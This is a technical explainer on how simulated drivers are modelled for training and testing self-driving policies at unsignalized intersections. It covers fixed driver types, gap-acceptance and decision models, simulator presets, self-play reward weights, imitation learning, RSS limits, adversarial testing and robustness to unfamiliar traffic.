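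How long a driver has waited may also affect the choice. *Generalized gap acceptance models for unsignalized intersections* (Abhishek, Boon and Mandjes, 2018) adds impatience and several classes of driver to the classical theory, in which a driver accepts every gap longer than a critical gap. The paper models how much traffic a side road can carry and doesn't measure how quickly drivers become impatient. If a waiting driver's critical gap shrank from 6 to 5 seconds, the driver would at first let an ego vehicle 5.5 seconds away pass, but would later pull out in front of one with the same gap. None of the Gothenburg drivers becomes less willing to yield the longer it waits at the line.

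### A decision that forms while the driver watches

In the Gothenburg simulators, the program draws a driver's intention before the car starts moving. Zgonnikov and colleagues modelled the choice as something that develops over a fraction of a second, while the driver looks at the oncoming car:

$$dx = \alpha\left[(\mathrm{TTA} + \beta d) - \theta_{\text{crit}}\right]dt + dW$$

Here $x$ is the evidence for going rather than staying, TTA is the time until the other car arrives, and $d$ is that car's distance. The constant $\beta$ sets the weight of distance relative to time, $\theta_{\text{crit}}$ is the point at which the evidence starts to favour staying, $\alpha$ is the driver's sensitivity to what they see, and $dW$ is random noise. The driver goes when $x$ reaches an upper boundary and stays when it reaches a lower one. The boundaries move closer together as the other car approaches,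 so a driver under time pressure decides on less evidence. Because of the noise, the same driver can go one time and stay the next, even with an identical gap.

The researchers fitted this model to each driver and then tested it on the group averages. For each of the nine combinations of time and distance, they used the other eight to predict the choices and response times. The predictions matched well except for the response times with the fastest car, which approached at 37.5 m/s. Two simpler models with fixed boundaries explained the choices equally well, but they didn't reproduce how people took longer to set off when the other car was further away in time. A simulator could therefore match how often people go and still get the timing wrong, and the timing determines where the cars end up.

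Zgonnikov and colleagues estimate that up to 15 percent of "go" trials could include a change of mind, in which the driver pulled forward and then stopped to let the other car pass. They couldn't distinguish these drivers from those who had decided to wait and were only inching forward. No driver in the Gothenburg studies starts to go and then gives way, though Tram's cautious driver brakes first and then goes.

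Bontje and Zgonnikov (2024), in *Are you sure?*, asked 17 drivers in a similar left-turn experiment how confident they were in their decisions. Confidence rose with the size of the gap among drivers who accepted it and fell among those who rejected it. A hidden setting of "yield" or "take way" can't represent how confident a driver is.

### How often drivers fail to yield

Drivers who must give way by law do not always behave like the give-way type. In late 2011, an observer spent 30 hours at each of two similar intersections in the Belgian province of Limburg and recorded 483 encounters between pairs of cars. Drivers violated the right of way in 8 percent of encounters where signs required traffic on one road to yield, and in 27 percent where the rule was to give way to the right.

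Violations were more likely when the driver who should have yielded arrived first, so people partly followed a rule of first come, first served. At the intersection without signs, drivers on the busier road also tended to behave as if they had priority. Two intersections are too few to give a general rate, but they show how much the mix of drivers can differ between places that look alike. The 2018 policy's observations included speeds and distances, from which the order of arrival could be inferred, but not who had the right of way. Its simulator chose driver types at random, so neither arrival order nor right of way affected them.

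### Does speed reveal an intention early?

A take-way driver on a clear road never slows down, so a driver who brakes for the intersection can't be that type. But real drivers often brake even when they mean to keep going. *Naturalistic yielding behavior of drivers at an unsignalized intersection* (2023) used bird's-eye recordings from the inD dataset to measure how drivers yielded to pedestrians and cyclists at a four-way intersection in Aachen, Germany. Drivers who met nobody, included for comparison, also tended to brake as they approached the middle of the intersection.

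This makes braking weaker evidence that a driver will stop. In the earlier belief example, only 20 percent of the drivers who meant to go slowed down, and one sign of slowing raised the probability of stopping from 50 to 80 percent. If 60 percent of them slow, the same sign raises it to only 57 percent. The policy would then need nine such signs instead of two to bring the chance of a take-way driver below the earlier 7 percent limit.

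Strelau and Deml (2026), in *Confident but incomplete*, looked for signs of drivers' intentions during the approach. In their driving simulator, three cars met at a T-intersection where everyone had to give way to the right. Given their directions of travel, each car had to yield to another, so nobody had a clear right of way. The 31 participants, nearly all young men, each drove through 18 such encounters with two programmed cars.

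Strelau and Deml compared people who went first with people who stopped, from 25 to 10 metres before the intersection, a stretch that takes about 1.8 seconds at the 30 km/h limit. The two groups drove and looked around differently only when they came from the left. Who went first depended on the combination of approach direction and order of arrival. A machine-learning classifier could predict who would go first from several observable features of the approach, although the researchers present this only as a proof of concept. A policy may therefore need to consider the layout and the other cars as well as a driver's speed.

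Participants generally didn't find these encounters ambiguous, even though the rules didn't specify who should go first. Eye tracking suggests this was because they often failed to look at one or more of the other cars during the approach. A driver who hasn't noticed the ego vehicle intends neither to yield to it nor to go first. Such a driver will move like a take-way driver but may brake hard when they notice the danger, which a take-way driver never does.

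### Reacting and negotiating

When two drivers negotiate a crossing, each responds to the other, so either can influence who goes first. In the 2020 simulator of Hoel and colleagues, the other cars stop or continue regardless of what the ego vehicle does. A policy trained there can learn to predict where the cars will be and choose a gap, but it can't learn that speeding up might make another driver yield or that slowing down might encourage one to go.

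The give-way drivers in the 2018 and 2019 papers do react, because they wait for crossing traffic to pass. The ego vehicle can therefore influence when such a driver moves, and a policy can learn that hesitating in front of one wastes time. But the ego vehicle cannot make a take-way driver yield or a give-way driver push ahead. Tram and colleagues put "negotiating behavior" in the title of their 2018 paper and hoped to capture how people interact informally, beyond the traffic rules. Their policy could learn only a narrower kind of behavior, which they said was not human-like.

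Real drivers respond to how other cars approach. Strelau and Deml cite an earlier experiment on the same kind of standoff, in which drivers went first if the other car braked and stopped if it drove assertively. This creates a problem for a policy that slows down to find out what another driver intends, because slowing down can change what that driver does. In the earlier encounter, slowing to 8 m/s delayed the ego vehicle's arrival from 5.0 to 6.0 seconds. A driver waiting at the line with a critical gap of 5.5 seconds would have stayed there if the ego vehicle had kept its speed, but pulled out if it slowed.

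Real encounters can also be safer than simulated ones, because most people who see a collision coming will brake, even if they have the right of way. A policy trained only with drivers who never do this may be too timid and wait for people who would have made room.

The assumption of fixed behaviour is weakest at the intersections studied here. *Resolving space-sharing conflicts in road user interactions through uncertainty reduction* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) cites observations that drivers adapt to each other mainly where no sign or signal determines who goes first.

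Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, argue that tests with cars that don't react can't show how well a self-driving car interacts. They think adding reactions isn't enough, because simple models such as the IDM are known to misrepresent human drivers. Tests with people are still small. In one of the most thorough tests they found, 24 participants each met the controller at an intersection only three times.

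### Models of two drivers who react to each other

Schumann and colleagues built a model in which both drivers react to each other. Each simulated driver holds beliefs about what the other will do and compares possible plans by their expected outcomes, including the value of learning more about the other driver. It replaces its current plan only after enough evidence has built up against it, which imitates human reaction times.

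The two cars approached a crossing at 10 m/s, one from 65 metres away and the other from up to 25 metres further back. The researchers ran 50 simulations for each of six starting gaps. When the drivers could judge each other only by their movements, the leading car always went first if it was at least 5 metres, or half a second, ahead. In one run, the driver behind began to brake after 3.8 seconds, and the leader noticed at 4.4 seconds and carried on without braking. Neither driver had started with a type, and the one behind became the give-way driver because it was due to arrive half a second later.

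With no lead at all, nearly half the encounters ended with both cars stationary:

| What the drivers could rely on | Deadlocks when both started equally far away |
|---|---|
| Each other's movements only | nearly half |
| Stop signs and a first-come rule | 20% |
| Asking and signalling who will yield | none |
| Signs, the first-come rule and signalling | none |

Rules helped only when both drivers applied them the same way. Some deadlocks occurred because each driver believed the other had arrived first. In other runs, the leading driver braked early for the stop sign and the one behind braked late and hard, so both thought they had priority. Collisions were still rare in that setting, at 0.83 percent of simulations.

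The researchers also programmed one car to signal that it would yield and then keep its speed. The reacting driver crashed mainly when it had a lead of about 3.5 to 5.5 metres. With a longer lead it crossed in time, and with a shorter one it became suspicious early enough to brake. A related paper by much the same team, *Emotion in an active inference model of human driving* (2026), simulated a driver who ignored a give-way sign. In one run, the driver with priority began to doubt after 3 seconds that the other would stop, and braked at 5 seconds. In another, it braked too late and the cars collided.

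All these results come from simulations, so the deadlock rates don't estimate how often real drivers get stuck. The comparison with human drivers used an earlier version of the model, in which only one driver reacts. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) tested that version on data from a Canadian driving-simulator study in which another car turned right on red into the driver's lane. For each of two variants, it compared 96 simulations with 26 human demonstrations that were not used to tune the model. The car that broke the rule followed a script, so the comparison tests how drivers respond to a violation, not why they commit one.

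### Are there three kinds of driver?

Researchers who sort recorded driving into styles often use three groups, much like the Gothenburg studies. In *StyleDrive*, Hao, Jing and colleagues (2025) labelled nearly 30,000 clips from the United States and Singapore as aggressive, normal or conservative. This table summarizes their rules for intersections and gives the results for those without traffic lights or stop signs:

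| Label | Main signs at an intersection | Share of clips |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | too close to the car ahead, high average speed or rapid acceleration | 12.2% |
| Normal | neither extreme | 85.8% |
| Conservative | wide margins, slow and smooth movement | 2.0% |

The rules depend on whether the car is turning and whether pedestrians are present, and they require more caution at intersections without lights than at those with them. Hao and colleagues set the thresholds from the distribution of the recorded driving, and experts adjusted them. The boundaries therefore divide a continuous range and don't show that drivers fall into three natural groups.

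A second set of labels came from an AI model that watched the videos. A clip counted as aggressive if either method labelled it aggressive, but as conservative only if both methods labelled it conservative. Hao and colleagues chose this rule because the AI model easily confused conservative with normal driving, whereas both methods usually detected aggressive driving. The rule partly explains the small share of conservative clips. When they tried more than three levels, the categories often became "ambiguous or overlapping".

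The labels contain useful information. When the researchers gave them to a system that plans a car's path, the average distance between the planned path and the one the human drove fell by 14 percent. Some improvement was to be expected, however, because the labels are based on how the human drove.

Unlike the Gothenburg types, these labels apply to single clips rather than to drivers. The 30,000 clips come from recordings of "over 16 drivers", so they don't represent thousands of people. During lane changes, 32.4 percent of clips counted as aggressive, which suggests that style depends on the situation, although the labeling rules differ there too. More importantly, the labels describe driving style, not how a driver responds to crossing traffic. Someone who accelerates quickly through an intersection may have the right of way, and someone who follows the car ahead too closely may still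 stop for crossing traffic. A programmer therefore can't use the share of aggressive clips to decide how many take-way drivers to include.

### Why researchers still use simple types

Simple driver models take little compute to run, which helps because a policy may need hundreds of thousands of practice crossings. In the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) find that rule-based models such as the IDM reproduce important features of traffic as a whole but have difficulty capturing the variety of individual drivers. They also see practical advantages in training one car and treating the others as part of its surroundings. Training is simpler, and the car has to infer what others intend from how they move, as it would on a real road.

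Simple types also have a clear meaning. Tram could compare his methods with an oracle only because his simulator stores each driver's true intention. Human data don't show intentions with the same certainty. Zgonnikov and colleagues could time a decision to go by the first press of the accelerator, but their recordings didn't show when a driver decided to stay.

A researcher can also test a policy against each type separately. A policy that collides only with take-way drivers likely has a different fault from one that deadlocks only with give-way drivers, and a test with only cautious drivers shows whether the policy crosses too soon after someone brakes. In recorded traffic, these situations are mixed together and some are rare. Take-way drivers are useful in these tests even if few people drive that way, because a policy that can't avoid a car that never brakes will also have trouble with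 a driver who isn't looking.

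## How else can simulated drivers be made to differ?

The word "aggressive" has more than one meaning in driving simulators. In the Gothenburg studies, it means that the driver intends not to yield at the intersection. In CARLA, a widely used open-source simulator, it describes a driving style with a higher top speed and shorter gaps. The alternatives to three fixed types vary either the intention or the style. In several of them, whether a driver yields depends on how the encounter develops rather than on a programmed intention.

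### Drawing values from a range

The simplest alternative keeps the IDM but draws each driver's values at random from a range. Consider three give-way drivers who approach at 12 m/s and differ only in their time gap and comfortable braking. With the other values from the earlier example, the formula gives these results:

| Driver | Time gap | Comfortable braking | Starts to brake |
|---|---|---|---|
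| Relaxed | 2 s | 1 m/s² | 110 m from the line |
| Earlier example | 1 s | 2 m/s² | 72 m |
| Hurried | 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 49 m |

All three drivers intend to yield, but this becomes visible at very different distances. At 60 metres, the hurried driver is still accelerating at 0.3 m/s². A policy that has learned to associate yielding with braking by 70 metres would misclassify this driver as a take-way driver and wait unnecessarily.

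Variation in desired speed can cause the more dangerous mistake, which is to take a take-way driver for a give-way one. Tram's thesis draws the starting speed and the desired speed separately, so a take-way driver may start at 12 m/s but want to drive at 10 m/s. The formula then makes it brake at 1.6 m/s² on a clear road, almost as hard as a give-way driver brakes 40 metres from the line. The difference shows only later, when the take-way driver nears 10 m/s and brakes less.

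Randomizing parameter values adds almost no computation, but it varies only the parameters already in the formula. The interPlan test scenarios include "conservative" and "assertive" IDM drivers. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues object in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) that these drivers still use the same model and differ only in reaction timing.

A continuous value can also determine when a driver yields. In the merging study by Bouton and colleagues, the cooperation level $c$ sets how much sooner the ego vehicle must arrive for the driver to give way. Each driver's $c$ is fixed, but its intention to yield or go can change with the arrival times. Under the same rule at a crossing, a driver 5 seconds away would yield to an ego vehicle 3 seconds away only if $c$ were above 0.6. With $c$ at 0.7, the same driver would go first if the ego vehicle were 4 seconds away.

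### Presets in common simulators

CARLA comes with three ready-made driving agents, whose main settings are:

| Setting | Cautious | Normal | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum speed | 40 km/h | 50 km/h | 70 km/h |
| Margin kept below the speed limit | 6 km/h | 3 km/h | 1 km/h |
| Distance that triggers an emergency stop | 6 m | 5 m | 4 m |
| Desired time to the car ahead | 3 s | 3 s | 3 s |

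None of these settings concerns who goes first at an intersection. All three agents, even the aggressive one, stop for a car in their way, whereas a take-way driver never does.

The driver classes in highway-env, a small simulator for reinforcement learning, also differ in driving style. If the gap to the car ahead is one metre too short, the aggressive class brakes at 0.5 m/s² and the defensive class at 2 m/s².

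SUMO, which simulates traffic across whole road networks, has separate settings for junctions. By default, cars that have the right of way cross without slowing down, much like take-way drivers. The setting jmIgnoreFoeProb is the probability, zero by default, that a driver will ignore a car with the right of way, and a companion setting restricts this to cars below a chosen speed. Another setting is the time gap, 1 second by default, that a driver must leave in front of or behind a car with the right of way. SUMO also has an impatience value, which can rise while a driver waits and makes the driver more willing to force others to brake.

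SUMO repeats the random draw for the probability setting at every simulation step, so a driver with a value of 0.1 who waits for ten steps has a 65 percent chance of ignoring the other car at least once. A programmer who wants one driver in ten to be a take-way driver should give a tenth of the cars a value of 1, rather than give every car a value of 0.1.

In *fixing bugs in a jammed simulation*, a thread on SUMO's user mailing list, Mirko points out that a vehicle's junction settings apply at every junction it meets. To change a driver's behaviour at one junction, the programmer has to change the vehicle's type as it approaches. The settings therefore describe a driver's general style of yielding, whereas a Gothenburg intention applies to a single crossing.

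### Weighing other people's delays

Another approach gives each driver an aim and lets the behaviour follow from it. Social value orientation, a concept from social psychology, describes how much someone cares about another person's outcome compared with their own. It is usually written as an angle $\varphi$:

$$U = \cos(\varphi)\,R_{\text{self}} + \sin(\varphi)\,R_{\text{other}}$$

At 0° the driver considers only their own reward $R_{\text{self}}$, at 45° both rewards count equally, and at 90° only the other person's counts. A negative angle describes a driver who gains from the other's loss.

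Suppose yielding would delay a driver by 2 seconds and going first would delay the ego vehicle by 4 seconds. If each second of delay costs one point, the driver's utility is $-2\cos\varphi$ for yielding and $-4\sin\varphi$ for going. Yielding is better when $\tan\varphi$ exceeds 0.5, or when the angle is above 27°. If going first would delay the ego vehicle by only 1 second, the threshold rises to 63°. A driver at 45° therefore yields in the first encounter and goes in the second. Three fixed driver types cannot produce this change in behavior, which resembles the way people accept or reject gaps.

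The drawback is that somebody has to choose the reward for each driver and solve for the best action, which also depends on what the ego vehicle will do. The angle does not determine style either, since a fast driver with a large angle would yield readily.

In *SUMMIT* (Luo, Cai and colleagues, 2020), which simulates dense traffic without enforced rules, drivers differ in a related property, the share of the effort each makes to avoid a collision. Each driver looks for the velocity closest to its preferred one among those that its vehicle can follow, that keep it on the road and that avoid a collision. If two cars are on course to collide, the program finds the smallest change in their relative velocity that would prevent it, and a number $\gamma$ sets how much of this change each driver makes. Two drivers who each make half of the change avoid the collision, while a careless driver with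 $\gamma$ near zero leaves nearly all of it to the other. Luo and colleagues treat such inner states, including whether a driver is attentive or distracted, as hidden variables for their planner to estimate.

### Reasoning about what the other driver will do

Level-k models vary how many steps ahead a driver reasons. A level-0 driver follows a simple rule and ignores everyone else. A level-1 driver chooses the best response to a level-0 driver, a level-2 driver the best response to level 1, and so on:

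$$\pi_k = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[R(\pi,\, \pi_{k-1})\right]$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the policy of a level-$k$ driver and $R$ the reward it receives when the other driver follows $\pi_{k-1}$.

Suppose a level-0 driver crosses as if the road were empty. The level-1 driver expects this and gives way. The level-2 driver expects others to give way and therefore goes. When two drivers meet, the outcome depends on both levels:

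| Levels | Outcome if neither revises its expectation |
|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | both wait |
| 1 and 2 | the level-2 driver goes first |
| 2 and 2 | both go, and they collide |

This again produces take-way and give-way drivers, but each now acts on what it expects other drivers to do, and failures occur when those expectations are wrong. A higher level does not in itself make a driver more or less aggressive, because the behaviour at each level depends on how level 0 is defined. If the level-0 driver stopped for everyone instead, level 1 would go and level 2 would give way.

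Programmers can use the same DQN method to train a level-1 policy in level-0 traffic, then a level-2 policy in level-1 traffic. Each extra level requires another training run. They also fix each driver's level in advance, so a level-2 driver keeps acting as if others will yield even after one of them has failed to, unless the programmers add a way to update that assumption.

### One network with many reward weights

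In self-play, copies of one policy drive all the cars. If every copy wanted the same things, the policy would only ever meet drivers like itself. Reward conditioning prevents this by giving each driver its own reward weights $c_i$, drawn at random, and including them in the network's input:

$$r = \sum_i c_i\, r_i, \qquad a \sim \pi(a \mid o, c)$$

Each term $r_i$ scores one aspect of driving, such as collisions, progress or comfort. The network receives the weights as input, so it learns which actions suit which priorities. A programmer can then choose a driving style by setting the weights, without retraining the network.

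In *Adaptive Behavior Generation for Autonomous Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wolf, Kurzer and colleagues (2018) had already added an adjustable desired behaviour to the reward and input of a DQN, but only for the ego vehicle and on motorways. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to every road user in a simulator called GigaFlow. A single network with six million parameters controlled all the cars, trucks, bicycles and pedestrians. Some of the resulting drivers were cautious, others tended to run red lights, and a very few would drive against traffic.

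Each driver's input contained its own weights and the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, but not the other drivers' weights, accelerations or destinations. The network had no memory, so unlike the 2018 Gothenburg policy, it could not recognize a driver from earlier movements. It had to learn behaviour that was safe enough with any other driver.

GigaFlow needed a lot of practice for this. One training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a machine with eight graphics processors. At less than $5 per million kilometres, the run cost under $8,000. Distelzweig and colleagues note that the method also shifts the engineers' design work from tuning one reward to choosing a range for every weight.

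In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to reproduce the approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and published their ranges. A driver gained 0.25 points for reaching a waypoint and lost $C(1+0.1v)$ points for hitting another vehicle, where $C$ was drawn between 0 and 1 and $v$ was the speed in m/s. In a collision at 10 m/s, a driver with $C=1$ loses 2 points, as much as it gains from eight waypoints, while one with $C=0.05$ loses 0.1 points, less than half of what it gains from one waypoint. Under the earlier formula for acceptable risk, lowering the penalty from 2 points to 0.1 raises the limit from 7 to 22 percent.

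The weights produced different drivers. At least one driver had a collision weight below 0.1 in 49 percent of collisions, compared with 19 percent of random pairs of drivers. But not every difference in weight changed behaviour. Drivers with a low penalty for leaving the road left it more often, while those with a penalty above 0.25 all avoided the edge equally well.

Distelzweig and colleagues made three named drivers from one such network by fixing ten weights and thresholds. The four that best show the contrast are:

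| Setting | Aggressive | Normal | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed above which a penalty applies | 45 m/s | 20 m/s | 10 m/s |
| Collision weight | 0.3 | 3 | 3 |
| Weight on comfort | 0 | 0.015 | 0.033 |
| Shortest time to collision without a penalty | 1 s | 3 s | 8 s |

These are styles, and even the time to collision refers only to the car ahead, not to crossing traffic. Yet the cautious drivers consistently yielded at intersections, so an intention to give way had emerged from the style. One stayed at the entrance for the whole simulation where the recorded human had driven straight in, and another reversed to make room for an aggressive driver. The simulator had no stop signs or traffic lights for them to obey.

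Distelzweig and colleagues checked the normal driver's settings by changing them one at a time. Reducing the collision weight from 3 to 0.3 raised the rate of at-fault collisions from 3.7 to 4.9 percent. Removing the comfort penalty raised the number of comfort violations from 0.62 to 5.12 per episode, but also made the car 0.84 m/s faster. Cutting the weight on lane alignment to about a fiftieth of its original value had no clear effect, so a programmer can't assume that a weight controls what its name suggests.

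Drivers trained through self-play also may not follow human conventions. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters in which a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line would have collided if both had kept a constant speed. The cars never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 percent of encounters. Hiding the stop line from the policy changed who yielded in only one encounter, so the cars had learned to negotiate without learning who has priority.

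Several newer systems keep the random weights or the self-play but change something else. *Pictura* (2026) gives every driver its own weights and vehicle dynamics and replaces the list of nearby objects with a rendered view from the car. *SPACeR* (2025) takes part of the reward from a model of human driving, because drivers who only maximize a hand-written reward may be unable to coordinate with people. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) adds a small amount of recorded human driving. With 100 training maps, 30 minutes of recordings reduced at-fault collisions in IDM traffic from 28.9 to 16.8 percent. Three hours reduced them less, and training on 10,000 maps without recordings reduced them to 3.2 percent.

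### Drivers learned from recordings

Imitation learning needs no hand-written reward. A network learns to predict what the human driver did next in a recorded situation. Many current models choose from a fixed vocabulary of short movements, much as a language model predicts the next word. Rahmani and colleagues distinguish centralized models, which produce the next movement of every road user together, from decentralized ones, in which each road user has its own policy.

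*Apollo World* (2026), a simulator from Baidu, has a centralized model with 2,048 movements for each category of road user. Each movement specifies a displacement and a change of heading. The model predicts each road user's next movement from everyone's recent motion and destinations, the map and the ego vehicle's current action. The destination includes no arrival time, so a driver may reach it by going first or by waiting. This choice develops step by step as the cars approach, and no variable stores it.

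By default, the program picks the most probable movement. To vary the drivers, it draws at random from the likely movements after adjusting their probabilities for aggressiveness (speed, acceleration and turning) and for danger (how close the movement brings the car to the ego vehicle in distance or time). In an invented example, the model gives an approaching driver a 60 percent chance of braking, a 30 percent chance of holding speed and a 10 percent chance of accelerating. An aggressive setting that halved the weight of braking and quadrupled the weight of accelerating would change the chances to 30, 30 and 40 percent. The method can make some behaviour in the recordings more frequent, but it cannot add movements to which the model gives zero probability.

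In a set of recordings with dense interactions, cars collided with the ego vehicle in 2.1 percent of cases at the most conservative setting, 3.8 percent at the default and 15.6 percent at the most aggressive. The adjustment can favour movements because they bring a car close to the ego vehicle, so these rates aren't estimates of how often aggressive human drivers collide.

If 70 percent of drivers yield in some situation, a simulator that always chooses the most probable movement will show every driver yielding and no take-way drivers. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ForSim*, found a similar problem when they simulated several candidate paths for each car. If the model chose its most likely path again at every step, the candidates soon merged into one. They instead had each simulated future stay as close as possible to its original path, while the other cars updated their responses.

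Imitation is also prone to covariate shift. The network trains on situations that human drivers got into, but once it drives, its own small errors lead to situations that the recordings don't contain, where its next error may be larger. Developers often correct this by letting the model drive in simulation and training it further on the results. For Apollo World, a final stage of reinforcement learning reduced collisions from 1.51 to 0.60 percent, but increased the average distance from the recorded paths from 0.74 to 0.78 metres over four seconds.

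Such models need a lot of data. Apollo World's training set has about 1.2 billion frames, most of which are unavailable outside the company. The models' drivers are also harder to interpret than Tram's, which have a stored intention.

### Limits on what others may do

A planner can also do without a model of typical drivers and assume the worst that another driver might reasonably do. Researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed this in 2017 as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It assumes that another driver may accelerate during a reaction time $\rho$ at no more than $a$, and will then brake at no less than $b$ if they have a duty to. From speed $v$, the driver may need this distance to stop:

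$$d = v\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v + a\rho)^2}{2b}$$

In the earlier encounter, the other car is 60 metres away at 12 m/s. With a reaction time of 1 second, acceleration up to 2 m/s² and braking of at least 4 m/s², it needs at most 37.5 metres to stop. While it is farther away than that, the ego vehicle can rely on it to yield if it is required to. A take-way driver passes the 37.5-metre mark after 1.9 seconds without having slowed, and the ego vehicle then has 0.6 seconds left to begin a comfortable stop.

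The result depends on the chosen limits. If the other driver might brake at only 2 m/s², the distance becomes 62 metres, and the ego vehicle could not have relied on that driver even at the start. The 2022 standard IEEE 2846 lists the kinds of assumption a safety model should make about other road users, such as their highest acceleration and longest reaction time, but does not set the values.

RSS classifies behaviour as inside or outside its limits, rather than classifying drivers as aggressive or cautious. It doesn't need to estimate anyone's intention, but it also doesn't describe how often drivers behave in any particular way. A policy that always plans for the worst case may also wait a long time in heavy traffic.

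### Searching for the driver who causes a crash

Adversarial methods turn the problem around. The ego vehicle's policy $\pi$ stays fixed, and a program searches for the behaviour $b$ of the other cars that is most likely to make it fail:

$$b^* = \arg\max_{b \,\in\, B}\; P(\text{collision} \mid \pi, b)$$

The set $B$ has to exclude absurd behaviour, because otherwise the search finds a driver who simply rams the ego vehicle. Programmers can restrict $B$ with limits like those of RSS or favour movements that are likely under a model of human driving.

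In the earlier encounter, such a search might start from a driver who brakes like a give-way driver but may speed up again at any moment, at 2 m/s² and to no more than 12 m/s. If the driver speeds up after 2.5 seconds, it reaches the conflict zone at 5.5 seconds, just before the ego vehicle leaves. If it speeds up after 3 seconds, it arrives too late to collide. The worst moment is therefore right after the ego vehicle's last chance to stop comfortably. Tram's cautious driver always switches after two seconds, but an adversary would choose the moment based on the policy under test.

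This driver moves gently for 2.5 seconds, but its only aim is to cause the collision, so it is neither aggressive nor cautious in the usual sense. A policy that tracks it closely can still avoid the collision by braking at 2.5 m/s² from 3 seconds on. The search would therefore expose a policy that stops tracking the driver once it has chosen to go.

Searching for adversarial drivers takes many simulated attempts, and the result applies only to the policy tested, since a retrained policy may have different weaknesses. The search may also find some collisions that no driver could have avoided. If engineers train a policy mainly against adversaries, it will learn to treat every driver as hostile and may wait for drivers who are slowing down to let it through.

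## What happens when other drivers behave unlike those in training?

A policy can also fail among drivers not designed to cause a crash, if they break a pattern that held in the training traffic. Researchers test for this by keeping the trained policy fixed and changing the other cars. In the intersection simulators from Gothenburg, they let cars overtake in one test and made them faster in another. Larger benchmarks replace the entire program that controls the traffic.

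### A car that overtakes the one that yields

In Tram's training simulator, the cars in a lane always stayed in the same order, so a driver who yielded also stopped everyone behind. To test his belief-state policies further, Tram let cars pass the car in front.

| Policy | Collisions, familiar drivers | Collisions, with overtaking | Goal reached, familiar drivers | Goal reached, with overtaking |
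|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 1.05% | 10.05% | 84.50% | 89.80% |
| QMDP-IE | 1.35% | 4.60% | 80.00% | 94.55% |
| QMDP | 5.70% | 5.95% | 71.95% | 79.70% |
| QID | 3.70% | 2.53% | 85.60% | 96.89% |
| QPF | 12.15% | 3.70% | 63.50% | 96.15% |

The oracle, which receives every driver's true type, went from the fewest collisions to the most. Collisions more than tripled for QMDP-IE, which feeds estimated types into the oracle's network. QID, whose network trained on type probabilities, now had the fewest.

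The oracle's labels were still correct in this test, but drivers with the same label could now behave differently than in training. Suppose a give-way driver has stopped at the line and a take-way driver approaches at 12 m/s, 40 metres behind. In training, with the example values used earlier, the take-way driver would brake at about 2 m/s². If it can overtake instead, it keeps its speed and reaches the conflict zone, 44 metres away, after 3.7 seconds. An ego vehicle 25 metres from the zone at 8 m/s would be inside it from 3.1 to 3.9 seconds, and the cars would collide. A network trained with exact labels may have learned that a take-way driver behind a stopped car is harmless.

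The collision is still avoidable after one second, when the ego vehicle is 17 metres from the zone and needs 16 metres to stop comfortably. By then the other car would have slowed to about 10 m/s in training, but here it is still doing 12 m/s. The oracle also observes this speed, but the labels had always identified which drivers would stop, so it had less incentive to learn to check. QID trained with probabilities that were often far from 0 or 1, which encouraged it to approach slowly and keep observing. Tram similarly explains that QID was more passive while gathering information, which reduced its uncertainty before it had to decide. He infers this from the outcomes and doesn't report how much each policy slowed down.

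Comparing the oracle with QMDP-IE supports this explanation, since both use the same network. The oracle had perfect information but collided more than twice as often. QMDP-IE's caution around drivers it was uncertain about probably protected it in some encounters where the oracle drove on.

The ego vehicle reached its goal in more episodes because overtaking also made the traffic easier to cross. Tram points out that overtaking created larger gaps between cars than the training simulator allowed. A take-way driver who would have waited in a queue could now clear the intersection and leave space behind the car. The share of episodes in which the ego vehicle stopped safely short of the intersection fell from 14.45 to 0.15 percent for the oracle, and from 10.40 to 0.11 percent for QID.

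This makes it hard to say how much of QID's improvement came from its training. QPF, the worst policy with familiar drivers, improved even more, which suggests that the larger gaps helped both. The reversal between QID and QMDP-IE is more informative because both faced the same kind of traffic. It also holds among only the episodes in which the ego vehicle crossed or collided, so more frequent crossings don't explain it. In those episodes, QMDP-IE's collision rate rose from 1.7 to 4.6 percent, while QID's fell from 4.1 to 2.5 percent.

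### Faster cars and a check for unfamiliar situations

Hoel and colleagues trained their policies among cars with desired speeds of 8 to 12 m/s, then tested them at speeds of up to 20 m/s. A car 55 metres from the crossing reaches it in about 4.6 seconds at 12 m/s and 2.8 seconds at 20 m/s. In one test with a car at 20 m/s, both a standard DQN and the researchers' method assigned higher Q-values to crossing first, which would have caused a collision.

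A standard DQN gives no indication of how reliable its Q-values are. Hoel and colleagues therefore trained an ensemble of ten networks and measured how much they disagreed. Each new experience had a 50 percent chance of entering each network's replay store, so the ten learned from different samples. The Q-value from network $k$ is

$$Q_k(s,a) = f_k(s,a) + \beta\,p_k(s,a)$$

Here $f_k$ is the network that learns, and $p_k$ is a second network with fixed random weights. The constant $\beta$, set to 1, scales the output of $p_k$. In situations that occur often in training, $f_k$ learns to compensate for $p_k$, so all ten sums are close together. In rare or new situations, $f_k$ has not learned to compensate, so the sums differ.

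The measure of disagreement is the standard deviation of the ten Q-values divided by their mean. For example, a mean of 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.03 gives a ratio of 0.04, which was about the average for the actions the trained policy chose. With the same mean, a standard deviation of 0.20 would give 0.25. In familiar tests, this ratio was below 0.15 for 99 percent of the chosen actions, so the researchers set the limit at 0.2.

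The policy discards every action above this limit and chooses the remaining action with the highest mean Q-value. If none remain, its emergency fallback is to give way, braking at up to 10 m/s² with no limit on jerk. The ego vehicle can then stop from 10 m/s within 5 metres, compared with 10 metres under the normal braking limit.

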